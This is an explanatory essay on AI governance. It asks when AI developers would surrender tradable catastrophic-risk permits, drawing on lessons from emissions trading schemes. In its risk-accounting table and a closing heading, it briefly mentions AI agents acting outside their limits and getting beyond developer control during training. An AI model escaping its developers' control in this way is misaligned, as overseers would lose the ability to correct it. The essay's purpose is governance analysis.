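# When AI developers should surrender risk permits: for a training run, a release or each model update

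## What a risk permit is and what the point of obligation decides

A risk permit is a tradable right to impose a stated probability of catastrophe. A regulator would decide how much risk of an AI catastrophe to tolerate from all developers combined, issue permits adding up to that amount, and require each developer to surrender enough to cover its share. The design comes from emissions trading, which governments have used against air pollution since the 1990s. No jurisdiction runs a market of this kind for AI. Most proposals for one would ration computing power rather than probability, and existing AI laws work on other principles.

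The designers of such a market would have to decide which event requires a developer to surrender permits. A developer might owe them when it starts training a model, when it puts the model into use, or again each time it changes the model. This choice determines what a developer has to pay for and which precautions would lower its bill.

### How cap-and-trade works

The European Union's Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and is the oldest cap-and-trade system in force, according to *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* by the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments that run or plan such systems. A regulator sets a cap on the total tonnes of greenhouse gas that the covered companies may emit, then issues allowances, one per tonne, up to that total. The EU mainly auctions them. A regulator can also give allowances away, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein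 and Bedi, 2026) describes the two usual formulas. A company receives allowances either for a fraction of its past emissions or for its output multiplied by a benchmark, which is the emissions per unit of output at a good plant. Companies can buy and sell allowances, or bank spare ones for a later year.

Trading matters because cutting emissions costs some companies much more than others. In an invented example, two factories each emit 100 tonnes and receive 80 allowances each. The first can cut emissions for €20 a tonne, the second only for €90. If each cuts its own 20 tonnes, they spend €2,200 between them. If the first cuts 40 tonnes and sells its 20 spare allowances to the second, they spend €800 on cuts between them, whatever the price of the allowances, and total emissions are still 160 tonnes.

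Each year, a covered company must then surrender (hand in) allowances to match its emissions of the year before, and the regulator cancels them. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, a company that falls short pays €100 for each missing tonne, rising with inflation, and the authorities publish its name. A fine protects the cap only if it is clearly higher than the price of an allowance, because otherwise companies will pay the fine and emit more than their allowances cover.

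Emissions from the covered sectors have fallen by more than 50 percent since 2005, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, though the cap was not the only cause. Christoph writes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that regulators issued too many allowances in the early years and the price crashed. A cap set above what companies would have emitted anyway doesn't constrain anyone, and a cap on AI risk could fail in the same way.

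### Probability in place of tonnes

A risk permit could cover a one-in-a-million chance of a specified catastrophe, rather than a tonne of emissions. A developer whose model has a 0.03 percent chance of causing that catastrophe would then need 300 permits. The number of permits can't be determined until the regulator defines which event it is counting and over what period. The choice of event matters because a model's chance of helping someone kill a thousand people may be many times its chance of helping to end humanity.

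Small probabilities can be added almost as tonnes can. Suppose one developer surrenders 300 permits for a 0.0003 chance of causing the catastrophe, and another surrenders 200 for a 0.0002 chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them produces the catastrophe is 0.0003 + 0.0002 − (0.0003 × 0.0002) = 0.00049994, or 499.94 millionths, compared with the 500 surrendered. However the risks are correlated, the simple sum is never lower than the combined chance, so a cap on the sum also limits the total risk, provided that the individual figures are right.

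When probabilities are large, adding up permits can noticeably overstate the combined risk. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as an example, a rule that each company "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". One percent is 10,000 permits, so five companies at that ceiling for a year would use 600,000 permits, which add up to a 60 percent risk. If the monthly risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 45 percent. Both figures are far above 1 percent because the rule limits each company's risk separately each month, instead of setting one cap that all companies share.

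How strict a cap would be depends on how dangerous AI development is, and people disagree about that. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a regulator trying to minimise the cumulative hazard of catastrophe, first with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and then with 25 percent. These figures are assumptions, not estimates, and would equal 750,000 and 250,000 permits. At either level of risk, an annual cap of 1,000 permits would come close to prohibiting development. For someone who puts the annual risk at one in a hundred thousand, or 10 permits, the same cap would be 100 times too high to have any effect.

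The deeper difference from carbon is that nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe the way a power plant operator can weigh coal, so somebody has to assign it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists two unsolved problems: how to define acceptable risk in a way that connects to actual harms, and how to keep risk figures comparable across developers while noticing how they accumulate. The second problem is serious if developers measure only marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what is already available. Ten companies could in turn release a model barely more dangerous than the last, each reporting almost no added risk, while the total climbs.

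A permit price is also useful only if a developer can reduce the risk it needs permits for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and safeguard their models, and rejects the view that it is fixed. If he is right, careful developers would need fewer permits and could sell the rest. If the risk were fixed, a permit market could still limit how many models companies build, but it could not reward them for building each one more carefully.

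Some other markets sound similar to risk permits but don't cap the probability of catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which move the financial loss to investors, who lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* describes two large exchange operators' plans for futures on the rental price of AI chips, which let companies hedge the cost of computing. Reuters' *US CFTC seeks comments on compute derivatives amid growing AI demand* reports that the American derivatives regulator has asked for comments on such contracts.

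### Event, party, measure and date

A rule about surrendering permits contains four decisions that people often conflate: which event creates the duty, who owes the permits, what the regulator measures, and when the permits are due. For a European power plant, the event is the burning of fuel, the plant's operator owes the permits, and the regulator measures tonnes of carbon dioxide or their equivalent in other gases. According to *Understanding the European Emissions Trading System*, a guide from the German emissions trading authority (DEHSt), operators work out the previous year's emissions by the end of March, accredited verifiers check them, and operators surrender the permits, called allowances, by the end of September. An operator that burns coal in January can therefore wait some twenty months before surrendering allowances for it.

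The point of obligation combines the event that triggers the surrender of permits with the party that must surrender them. ICAP's *Scope and Coverage* calls it the point of regulation and says that choosing it means weighing how well the regulator can measure different actors' emissions, how many actors there are, and how far each can cut emissions.

The event that creates the duty to surrender permits can determine whether an AI company owes any at all. A company might train a model, find it alarming in testing and lock it away. If the duty arises when training starts, the company owes permits even though no customer ever used the model. If the duty arises at release, it owes none, even if its own staff had been running the model for six months before it was locked away. Which outcome is wrong depends on the stage at which the danger arises.

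Who must surrender permits is a separate question from which event triggers the obligation. When a business builds a product on a model that it reaches over the internet, the regulator could require permits from the developer, the owner of the data centre or the business itself, and the triggering event would be the same. The regulator might count the months a service runs or the queries it answers, or require a flat number of permits per model. Whatever it counts is the activity measure, and the probability assigned to each unit is the risk factor. With an invented risk factor of 20 millionths per month of service, a year of service would require 240 permits.

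Timing matters more for risk permits than for carbon allowances. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether the power company surrenders its allowance one month later or twenty, and the company will normally still exist to do so. A developer that runs a dangerous model without enough permits has already imposed the risk, and if a catastrophe follows, there may be nobody left to collect from. This is a strong reason to require permits before the risky activity begins. But the number due before a training run can be based only on the plan, so the regulator would need a way to correct it if the run turned out larger.

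None of these choices determines who ultimately bears the cost. In California, fuel suppliers must surrender allowances for the fuel that other people burn in vehicles and buildings, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*. A gallon of petrol releases a little under 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so at an assumed allowance price of $30 a tonne, the supplier's cost is about 27 cents a gallon. If the supplier raises its pump price by that much, drivers pay all of it. If drivers respond by buying less, the supplier may have to absorb part of the cost. An AI developer that surrendered permits for a hosted model could raise its subscription prices in the same way. The case for making a particular party surrender permits therefore has to rest much more on who can be measured and who can reduce the risk than on who ought to pay.

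### A model's life, in order

For AI, the possible events are stages in the life of a model. The first is pre-training, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text and other data well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before such runs, and describes a frontier run as expensive, lengthy and preceded by a good deal of planning. The company knows the start date in advance.

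The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Large reinforcement-learning stages before first deployment count as part of the training run, although much of the work is the model producing answers, as it does in use. Staff and outside evaluators also test the model for dangerous abilities, sometimes on early versions while training continues.

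The next stage is internal deployment, when the company that built the model uses it in-house, often to write code and help with research on its successor. The public sees little of this stage. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The article also reports that Anthropic is delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, pushing back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and pausing the general release of new ones. A company can evidently hold back each step separately, which suggests that a regulator could attach a separate duty to each.

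Release means making the model available outside the company, either as a hosted service or as open weights. With a hosted service, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send requests to them. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten its filters or switch the model off. With open weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers of open-weight models often have no feasible way to monitor use. The law professor Ellen Goodman said at a panel in September 2026, "No one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, 2026).

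The model keeps changing after release. The developer may train it further, loosen or tighten a filter, or connect it to new tools, and each of these is an update. Other companies may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. They can do this through the developer's service, where the developer can see it, or on their own machines if the weights are open.

The order is less clear in practice. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power. Their category of internal inference, meaning running a model for the company's own purposes, includes evaluations, in-house coding agents and the practice attempts of reinforcement learning. They also separate out the customer traffic that feeds back into training. A rule that requires developers to surrender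 permits for "training" or for "use" would need a definition for each of these borderline activities.

### What existing rules and the nearest proposals count

Existing law attaches consequences to the size of a training run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the two best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. A developer that crosses such a threshold takes on duties but doesn't have to surrender any scarce permits, and a developer that stays below it has no unused permits to sell.

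The proposals closest to a permit market do create scarcity, mostly of computing power, but they differ on which computing to count. Christoph would require tradable compute permits for high-stakes training runs, whereas Bornstein and Bedi would cap the power that companies use on inference for customers and leave training alone. Larsen and Dean do not propose permits, but their plan conflicts with a cap on inference. They would limit research that makes models more capable to, for instance, 15 percent of a company's computing power, and move the rest towards uses such as serving customers and safety research.

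Some of this comes from different aims. Bornstein and Bedi want lower emissions and more room for small companies, and catastrophe is not their subject. Larsen and Dean want to delay the point at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. But safety-minded writers also disagree about whether to cap computing power. Lifland and colleagues regard such caps as imperfect proxies for risk. Their monthly ceiling, the main exception to the pattern, limits probability itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which summarises his November essay, Amodei would rather block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He also wants companies to assess risk whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, not only at release.

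A designer also can't avoid choosing between training and use on the grounds that one of them is negligible. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that training a state-of-the-art model takes close to 10^27 operations, and that a company with OpenAI's traffic uses about as many in a year of answering its users.

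## How emissions trading chooses between upstream and downstream

Carbon regulators face the same kind of choice. Fossil carbon changes hands several times between the oil well and the exhaust pipe, and a regulator can demand allowances at any of those points, with the earlier ones called upstream and the later ones downstream. *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy* (Mansur, 2012) describes six stages for American petrol. Companies extract crude oil, transport it, refine it, move the petrol to wholesale terminals and truck it to filling stations, and then drivers burn it. Most of the carbon dioxide comes from the last stage, where a regulator would also have to deal with the most people.

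"Upstream" and "downstream" are relative terms, and people use them loosely. In debates about petrol, "upstream" usually means the refinery, which comes before the pollution. In debates about electricity, it can mean the power plant, which is itself the polluter, while "downstream" means the company that sells the power to customers. The economics depends on how far the obligation is from the point where the harm occurs.

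### How a firm responds to each kind of charge

In Mansur's model, a firm that makes a polluting product chooses its output (q), the carbon in its fuel per unit of output (F) and the share of that carbon that escapes into the air (r). Its emissions are q × F × r. A power company can therefore emit less by generating less electricity, switching from coal to gas, or capturing carbon before it leaves the chimney. Carbon capture is a form of end-of-pipe abatement, which reduces the harm after the firm has used the fuel. Without regulation, the firm has no reason to pay for this abatement, so all the carbon escapes and r equals 1.

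The regulator can charge for the carbon in the fuel, at a rate t, or for the carbon emitted, at a rate τ. Each rate can be a tax or the price of an allowance. The firm's profit is then:

profit = Pq − c(q) − tFq − τFrq − A(q, F) − B(q, F, r)

Here P is the price of the product, c(q) is the ordinary cost of production, A is the extra cost of using less fuel or cleaner fuel, and B is the cost of end-of-pipe equipment.

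The firm will keep reducing r as long as the next reduction saves more than the extra spending on equipment, B. Of the two charges, only the charge on emissions, τFrq, depends on r, so a small reduction saves τFq per unit of r. If the regulator charges for fuel alone, τ is zero and reducing r saves nothing, however cheap the equipment. The firm still gains by producing less or buying cleaner fuel, because q and F both appear in the fuel charge.

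Mansur's historical example is sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The 1990 amendments to the American Clean Air Act created a market in allowances for power plants' emissions. Companies could comply by burning low-sulphur coal or by installing scrubbers, which remove the gas from the exhaust, and many installed scrubbers. If the government had instead charged for the sulphur in the coal, companies would have had no reason to install them.

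Some invented numbers show the size of the loss. A plant burns coal whose sulphur would produce 10,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, and the charge is $300 a tonne. A scrubber would remove 9,000 tonnes for $1.8 million, while cleaner coal would avoid 5,000 tonnes for $1.25 million. If the plant pays for what leaves the chimney, the scrubber lowers its total cost from $3 million to $2.1 million and cleaner coal lowers it only to $2.75 million, so it installs the scrubber. If the plant pays for the sulphur in its coal, the scrubber raises its total cost to $4.8 million, so it buys the cleaner coal. The fuel charge therefore cuts emissions by 5,000 tonnes instead of 9,000, at $250 a tonne instead of $200.

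A regulator could raise the fuel charge until it got the larger cut, but firms would then use expensive methods and leave cheaper ones unused. Mansur measures this waste as the extra cost of reaching a target through output and fuel alone rather than by the cheapest mix of methods. Suppose firms must cut 100 tonnes, and they can do it through output and fuel or with end-of-pipe equipment. With either method, the first tonne costs about $1, the second $2 and so on. Splitting the work equally between the two costs roughly $2,500, while doing all of it through output and fuel costs roughly $5,000. The gap may widen over time, because firms that pay only for inputs have no incentive to develop better end-of-pipe equipment.

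An AI misuse filter is also end-of-pipe abatement, since it blocks dangerous requests after the model has been trained. If a developer owed permits strictly according to the computing used in training, it would owe the same number with or without the filter.

### The four costs of each link

Charging the polluter can still be the wrong choice, because there may be millions of polluters to monitor. Mansur's full rule is to regulate the link in the chain with the lowest total of four costs:

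forgone cheap abatement + (monitoring cost per agent × number of agents) + leakage damage + expected losses from offsets

The first term is the waste described above. It is zero at the polluting link, and Mansur expects it to grow with distance upstream or downstream.

The cost of monitoring varies greatly along the petrol supply chain. The table uses Mansur's counts of agents in the United States and an illustrative monitoring cost of $100 per agent.

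| Link | Approximate number | Monitoring cost at $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Refineries | 150 | $15,000 |
| Wholesale terminals | 390 | $39,000 |
| Filling stations | 105,000 | $10.5 million |
| Vehicles | 244 million | $24.4 billion |

A flat $100 is unrealistic, since auditing a refinery costs far more than checking a car. But even at $1 million each, monitoring all 150 refineries would cost $150 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of monitoring vehicles. Charging drivers directly would make sense only if it led to abatement worth about $100 per vehicle that a charge on refineries could not achieve. A charge on refineries already encourages people to drive less and buy more efficient cars, because it raises the pump price. The only additional abatement would come from capturing carbon from the exhaust of moving cars, which nobody can do cheaply.

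Regulating further upstream does not always mean regulating fewer parties. More firms extract oil around the world than own American refineries. The best point to regulate can also change as better technology makes monitoring cheaper, and Mansur thought that regulating 250 million vehicles might eventually become feasible.

Leakage is a rise in emissions among firms the regulator doesn't cover. When a charge raises the price of a product, foreign firms that don't pay the charge can sell more. Mansur calculates the damage as their extra output multiplied by their emissions per unit and by the harm per tonne. Other things being equal, the regulator should choose the link in the supply chain where uncovered firms are least able to expand.

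Researchers disagree about where that link lies. *Regulation at the source?* (Foramitti, Savin and van den Bergh, 2021) simulated 30 fuel suppliers and 30 manufacturers over 200 rounds of trading, and ran the simulation 64,000 times under different assumptions. Only upstream regulation raised the price of fuel. That helped when the policy covered only some firms, because uncovered manufacturers also had to pay the higher price. The simulation does not represent a particular country, so it illustrates a mechanism but not the size of the effect. The paper also cites a study of Norway by Fæhn and others that found more leakage from upstream regulation, because buyers could easily replace Norwegian fuel with fuel from elsewhere. The two findings are compatible if the deciding factor is how easily outsiders can replace the missing supply.

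Offsets are credits for reductions that the main charge doesn't reward. A regulator that charges for fuel can use them to restore the incentive for end-of-pipe abatement. But to award the right number, it has to know how much a firm would have emitted without them, which the firm knows better than the regulator does.

Suppose a regulator expects a plant to emit 1,000 tonnes, but the plant knows it would emit only 900. New equipment costing $5,000 would cut emissions to 850. At $50 a tonne, the plant installs the equipment because it would earn credits for 150 tonnes, worth $7,500. The real reduction is 50 tonnes, worth $2,500, which is half the cost of the equipment. The plant can also sell the 100 undeserved credits to firms that will use them to emit more. If each tonne does $50 of harm, the scheme loses $2,500 on the equipment and another $5,000 through the extra emissions.

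Setting other plants' baselines too low doesn't cancel this out, because those plants can decline to take part. Offsets therefore attract the plants with generous baselines. Mansur concludes that offsets can raise both costs and emissions, even if the regulator's estimates are right on average.

### When the choice makes no difference

If firms can't change the share of carbon that escapes, the first of Mansur's four costs disappears and an upstream charge leads to the same outcome as a downstream one. Mansur calls this the irrelevance result, a name he takes from Chiu, Mansley and Morgan's 1998 paper on the war on drugs. He shows that it holds even when one monopoly sells to another.

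In a simple example, a refinery is the only supplier of a distributor, which is the only seller to the public. Customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the retail price. Without a carbon charge, the refinery has no costs, the distributor pays only the wholesale price, and the retail price is $75. A charge of $10 per unit raises the retail price to $77.50, whichever company owes it. The wholesale price is $55 if the refinery owes the charge and $45 if the distributor does. Customers buy 22.5 units either way, and each company makes the same profit, because the $10 difference in the wholesale price offsets the charge.

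Some critics of upstream charges worry that companies with market power will add a margin to the charge at every step. In this example the retail price rises by only $2.50. With a different pattern of demand it could rise by more than $10, but the increase would be the same whichever company owed the charge.

The result also depends on companies being free to adjust their prices. Mansur reports that Metcalf and Weisbach, two scholars of carbon taxes, were concerned that state regulators who control an electricity company's prices might not let it charge customers for the value of allowances it received free. The regulators would normally let it pass on a higher fuel bill, so an upstream charge would reach customers even if a downstream one did not.

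For AI, the choice between upstream and downstream permits would be irrelevant only if all models trained with the same amount of computing were equally dangerous, whatever their developers did afterwards. If they were, a permit market would lose little by charging for training alone.

### Coverage, transaction costs and targeting

New Zealand's planners had to apply these ideas to a whole economy. *Emissions Trading in New Zealand* (Small and Kerr, 2007) proposed three criteria for choosing the point of obligation. The chosen point should cover emissions comprehensively, keep transaction costs low and give the most clearly targeted incentives to reduce emissions. Transaction costs are lowest where there are few parties and the necessary records already exist. Having few parties also makes complete coverage easier.

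For transport fuel, all three criteria favour charging the oil companies. There are only a few of them, and the carbon dioxide from a litre of fuel doesn't depend on which engine burns it. The choice is harder for electricity. There may be few enough generators and retailers to charge either, but a retailer can't tell whether the power it sells came from a coal plant or a dam. Retailers would therefore owe allowances at the average rate for the whole sector, and a company that built a new coal plant would pay only part of the cost of its pollution. For this reason, Small and Kerr preferred to charge generators.

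Small and Kerr argued that the party owing allowances need not be the one best able to cut emissions, since it can pay others to do so and the price is passed along the supply chain anyway. ICAP, by contrast, considers it usually most effective to regulate whoever has the most control over abatement, often at the point where the gas is emitted. Small and Kerr made an exception for cases where the regulator can't measure emissions accurately at every link, which narrows the disagreement. For example, a refinery that passes on the price of carbon to drivers can't give one of them a discount for a clean exhaust that nobody has measured.

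Resources for the Future, an American research institute, considers the point of regulation much less important to overall cost than the number of sources a programme covers. That is reasonable for carbon from burned fuel, because the amount of fuel sold is a good guide to the amount of carbon emitted, but it would not have been true of sulphur.

### What the schemes chose

The EU's first emissions trading system puts the obligation on the installation, such as a power plant or steelworks, so an operator benefits from any method of reducing its emissions. According to Motu's *Review of proposed New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme*, industry lobbying also influenced this choice and harmed both the system's coverage and its treatment of companies entering or leaving the market. The review compared Europe's system unfavourably with a design that Kerr, who worked at the research institute Motu,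 had helped to shape.

The European Commission's July 2026 proposal to overhaul the EU carbon market would let companies that invest in cutting carbon receive free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034, and would cover flights beyond Europe of less than 5,000 kilometres, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*. The obligation would stay with polluters rather than move to their fuel suppliers. Parliament and the member states were due to settle their positions in December, according to UA.News' *Polish MEPs propose postponing ETS2 until 2031*.

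The EU chose the opposite approach for heating and road transport. Its second system, ETS2, applies upstream to fuel distributors, as The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* explains. These companies will have to monitor the emissions from the fuel they sell and surrender allowances to match. The reasons are the same as for American petrol. Europe has far more boilers and cars than fuel distributors, and people who own boilers and cars have almost no way to capture the carbon.

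Companies began monitoring and reporting under ETS2 in 2025. The obligation to surrender allowances is due to start in January 2028, and the first surrender deadline is apparently in May 2029, according to The Rio Times' *Why the EU Fuel Carbon Market Faces a Delay Fight* (2026). In November 2026 the prime ministers of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia asked for a delay until 2030, while eight climate ministers, including Germany's, opposed one. Nineteen member states have written the system into national law, but the Czech government refuses to, according to the Czech newsletter Dekarbo update's *Průmyslu se nelíbí, že česká vláda ignoruje ETS2*. The four prime ministers object to what households will pay, even though households will never surrender an allowance, so moving an obligation upstream reduces the paperwork but not the political opposition to the price.

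California's emissions trading programme requires allowances at different points in the supply chain for road fuel and electricity. For petrol and diesel, the company that owns the fuel as it leaves the wholesale terminal owes the allowances. For electricity, the "first deliverer" owes them, which is either the operator of a power plant inside California or the company that imports power from outside. The programme covers importers because California can't regulate a coal plant in another state, and if only plants in California owed allowances, utilities could avoid the cost by importing power.

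Charging importers creates a problem that Mansur calls reshuffling. Suppose a company in a neighbouring state owns a dam and a coal plant and sells power from both to local customers and to California. It can assign the dam's output to California and the coal plant's to local customers. California's importers then owe fewer allowances, though both plants run as before. California prohibits such swaps, but electricity is hard to trace, so a regulator has trouble telling them from ordinary trade.

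New Zealand regulates energy emissions upstream by default, charging the producers and importers of coal, gas and liquid fuels. *Going to the Source* (Duscha and Kerr, 2014) described its scheme as the only one entirely upstream for energy. According to *Evolution of the NZ ETS* (Leining, Allan and Kerr), 98 energy companies were required to take part in June 2016 and another 11 had volunteered.

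New Zealand didn't apply the upstream principle everywhere. At first, importers of sulphur hexafluoride, a greenhouse gas used in electrical switchgear, had to surrender units, the country's name for allowances. In 2012 the government moved the duty to the companies that operate the switchgear, which brought their obligations closer to the national emissions accounts. For forests planted before 1990, the landowner normally has to surrender units for deforestation. If someone else holds the right to clear the trees and the landowner has no control over the decision, the holder of that right must surrender the units instead.

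Farming produced the longest dispute. About half of New Zealand's emissions are methane, and nearly all of that comes from farms, mainly from digestion in cows and sheep. The government first proposed to charge the processors that buy milk and meat, because there are far fewer processors than farms. Farmers' groups generally wanted the obligation on the farm. Leining and colleagues recount that officials acknowledged a charge on processors would work much like a levy on each kilogram of product.

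Suppose two dairy farms each deliver a million litres of milk, and one has cut its methane by a fifth with a feed additive. A processor that owes allowances by the litre will pass the same charge on to both. The farmer who bought the additive saves nothing, like the owner of the scrubber under a charge on sulphur in coal. An obligation can therefore fail to reward a polluter for cutting emissions whether it falls downstream, on the processor, or upstream, on the coal supplier.

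Small and Kerr noted that a dairy processor's records could be a more accurate guide to emissions than a simple count of cows, because emissions follow milk production more closely than herd size. The best measure would combine animal numbers with productivity, and only farms could supply that. The 2008 law made processors responsible by default and allowed the government to switch to farmers by regulation. Almost everyone who made a submission to a 2011 review preferred to make farms responsible, and the accounting firm KPMG also favoured the farm business owner in a 2012 analysis. That year the government left the obligation with processors and postponed it indefinitely.

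It has never come into force. The government exempted agriculture from the scheme in 2024, according to The Spinoff, and ruled out a tax on farm methane in October 2025, according to the National Party's *Government sets methane targets for 2050* (2025). In September 2026 the farmers' lobby Federated Farmers (2026) welcomed the opposition Labour Party's statement that it would not campaign on taxing farm emissions either. *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026) reports that the November election left the governing coalition one seat short of a majority, and that the coalition stayed on as a caretaker while parties negotiated.

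In the meantime, farmers have little reason to use equipment that only reduces methane. The head of AgriZeroNZ, a partnership of government and industry that funds such equipment, said farmers would need some sort of payment unless the equipment also made their animals more productive, according to RNZ's *Farmers should be paid to use methane-busting tools* (2026). A New Zealand company is developing one example, a methane-inhibiting capsule for cattle. A levy on each kilogram of beef wouldn't have helped to sell the capsule, because the levy would have been the same with or without it.

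### Charging once and crediting captured carbon

A scheme that mixes upstream and downstream obligations can charge for the same tonne of emissions twice. A refinery might surrender an allowance for fuel oil, then sell the oil to a power plant that must surrender another when it burns it. If allowances cost $50 and the refinery passes on its cost, the plant pays $100 a tonne and will spend up to that much to avoid emitting one. A company that pays only once will turn down a reduction costing $60. Companies therefore make expensive cuts while cheaper ones are available, which is why Mansur insists that supply chains regulated upstream must not overlap with those regulated downstream.

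Schemes usually avoid charging twice for the same emissions by exempting fuel sold to someone who already owes allowances for it. California subtracts the gas that a supplier delivers to large plants that have their own obligations. New Zealand lets large fuel users choose to surrender units themselves, and their supplier then owes nothing for the fuel they buy. Some users chose this because they thought they could buy units more cheaply than their suppliers did. New Zealand also exempts fuel that leaves a refinery for export.

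Exemptions require the supplier to know who its customers are. The European Commission has acknowledged that fuel suppliers under ETS2 can't always determine which category a final customer belongs to, so some customers will pay for emissions the system isn't meant to cover. It has drafted rules for governments to compensate them, according to Průmyslová ekologie's *Evropská komise připravuje pravidla pro kompenzace nákladů na emisní povolenky*. Compensation would depend on the average auction price in the period when the customer bought the fuel and should arrive by the end of the following calendar year. Governments would also report how many allowances suppliers had surrendered for such emissions, so that the EU could adjust the total number it issues. Without that adjustment, each unnecessary surrender would leave one fewer allowance for the emissions the cap covers.

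Carbon capture creates the opposite problem. An upstream supplier surrenders allowances as if all the carbon in its fuel will reach the air, so if a factory captures some of it and stores it permanently, the allowances surrendered exceed the emissions. The EU's first system needs no correction, because a plant doesn't have to surrender allowances for carbon that it captures and sends to permanent storage. An upstream scheme has to compensate for the excess, and Small and Kerr proposed credits for industrial coal users who install and use capture equipment. New Zealand's scheme lets companies join voluntarily if they carry out certain removal activities, or if they export or destroy synthetic greenhouse gases.

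Such a credit is much safer than the offset in the earlier example. The supplier has already surrendered allowances for a known amount of carbon, so the regulator only has to measure how much the factory stored and refund that amount, without guessing what the factory would have emitted. Mansur mentions deposit-refund systems as a way to combine cheap upstream monitoring with a reward for downstream abatement. The refund must not exceed the original charge, and the regulator needs a remedy if the stored carbon later escapes. In New Zealand, owners of forests planted after 1989 who join the scheme receive units as their trees absorb carbon and must surrender units if they harvest or clear the trees.

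An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by requiring permits for a training run and refunding permits for safeguards added later. But an engineer can measure stored carbon, whereas a regulator would have to estimate how much a safeguard had reduced the probability of catastrophe. If the regulator overestimated this, the developer could sell permits for a risk reduction that never happened, as the plant did with its undeserved offsets. A later update that weakened the safeguard would be like felling a credited forest, and would have to create a new obligation to surrender permits.

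### Where upstream works

An upstream obligation works well when few companies handle the input and they keep records that a regulator can audit. The link between the input and the harm must also be stable enough that measuring the input gives a good estimate of the harm. Finally, companies further down the chain should have few cheap ways to reduce the harm, or there should be a reliable way to measure and credit their reductions. Petrol meets these conditions. Coal with scrubbers fails the last, since the plant that burns it can remove most of the sulphur cheaply.

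Few companies train frontier models, so AI appears to meet the first condition at least as well as petrol does. The other two conditions depend on how much a developer can change a model's danger after training it. Amodei thinks risk varies with how carefully companies inspect and safeguard their models, which implies that they can change it considerably. If so, a permit charge based on training alone would repeat the mistake of charging for sulphur in coal.

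## Where in a model's life catastrophic risk is incurred

A regulator has to know when developers take on catastrophic risk before it can decide when they should surrender permits. Months can pass between the step that makes a catastrophe possible and the catastrophe itself, and there is usually a point in between after which nobody can prevent it.

These moments are easy to tell apart with coal. A mining company creates a risk to the climate when it digs up the coal, and a power company commits that risk when it burns the coal, because removing the carbon dioxide from the air is close to impossible. The damage follows over decades, but Europe's emissions trading system charges the power company for burning the coal, before that damage occurs.

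An AI developer creates risk when it trains a model that could, for instance, shut down a power grid. It can still cancel that risk by retraining or deleting the model. The risk becomes committed when nobody can cancel it anymore, for example because a thief has copied the weights or the developer has published them. The risk is realised if the harm occurs. A regulator should collect permits before the risk is committed, so that a developer that can't afford them can still decide not to go ahead.

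### Adding up a model's risk

Some of the risk comes from single events and some builds up over time. Publishing a model's weights is a single event. Running a hosted service adds a little risk every month, and the probability of catastrophe per month is the service's hazard rate. Over a model's life:

total risk ≈ p(training) + h(theft) × months held + h(internal) × months in internal use + h(hosted) × months in service + p(open) + p(changes)

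Each p is a one-off probability of catastrophe and each h is a monthly hazard rate.

| Term | Route to catastrophe | When the risk becomes committed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | An agent acts outside its limits during training or testing | When the agent gets beyond the developer's control |
| Theft | Someone steals the weights and misuses them | When the thief has a copy |
| Internal | Staff misuse the model or lose control of it | Month by month |
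| Hosted | Customers misuse the model or lose control of it | Month by month |
| Open | Anyone who downloads the weights does the same | On the day of publication |
| Changes | A later change makes any of these more likely | When the changed model goes into use |

In an invented example, training a model adds 40 millionths to catastrophic risk. Holding the weights adds 1 millionth a month for 18 months, using the model internally adds 8 a month for 6 months, and selling access to it adds 12 a month for 12 months. The total is 40 + 18 + 48 + 144 = 250 millionths, or 250 permits.

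Adding up the risks of the stages slightly overstates the total risk, because it double-counts the rare cases in which two stages would each have caused a catastrophe. The same happens when a regulator adds up the permits of several developers. If the risks are independent, the exact total is 249.97 millionths.

Hazard rates also change. If the developer loosens a filter halfway through the year of service and the rate rises from 12 to 17 millionths a month, the increase adds 30 millionths over the remaining six months. The changes term covers this added risk.

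### Agents that act outside their limits in training and testing

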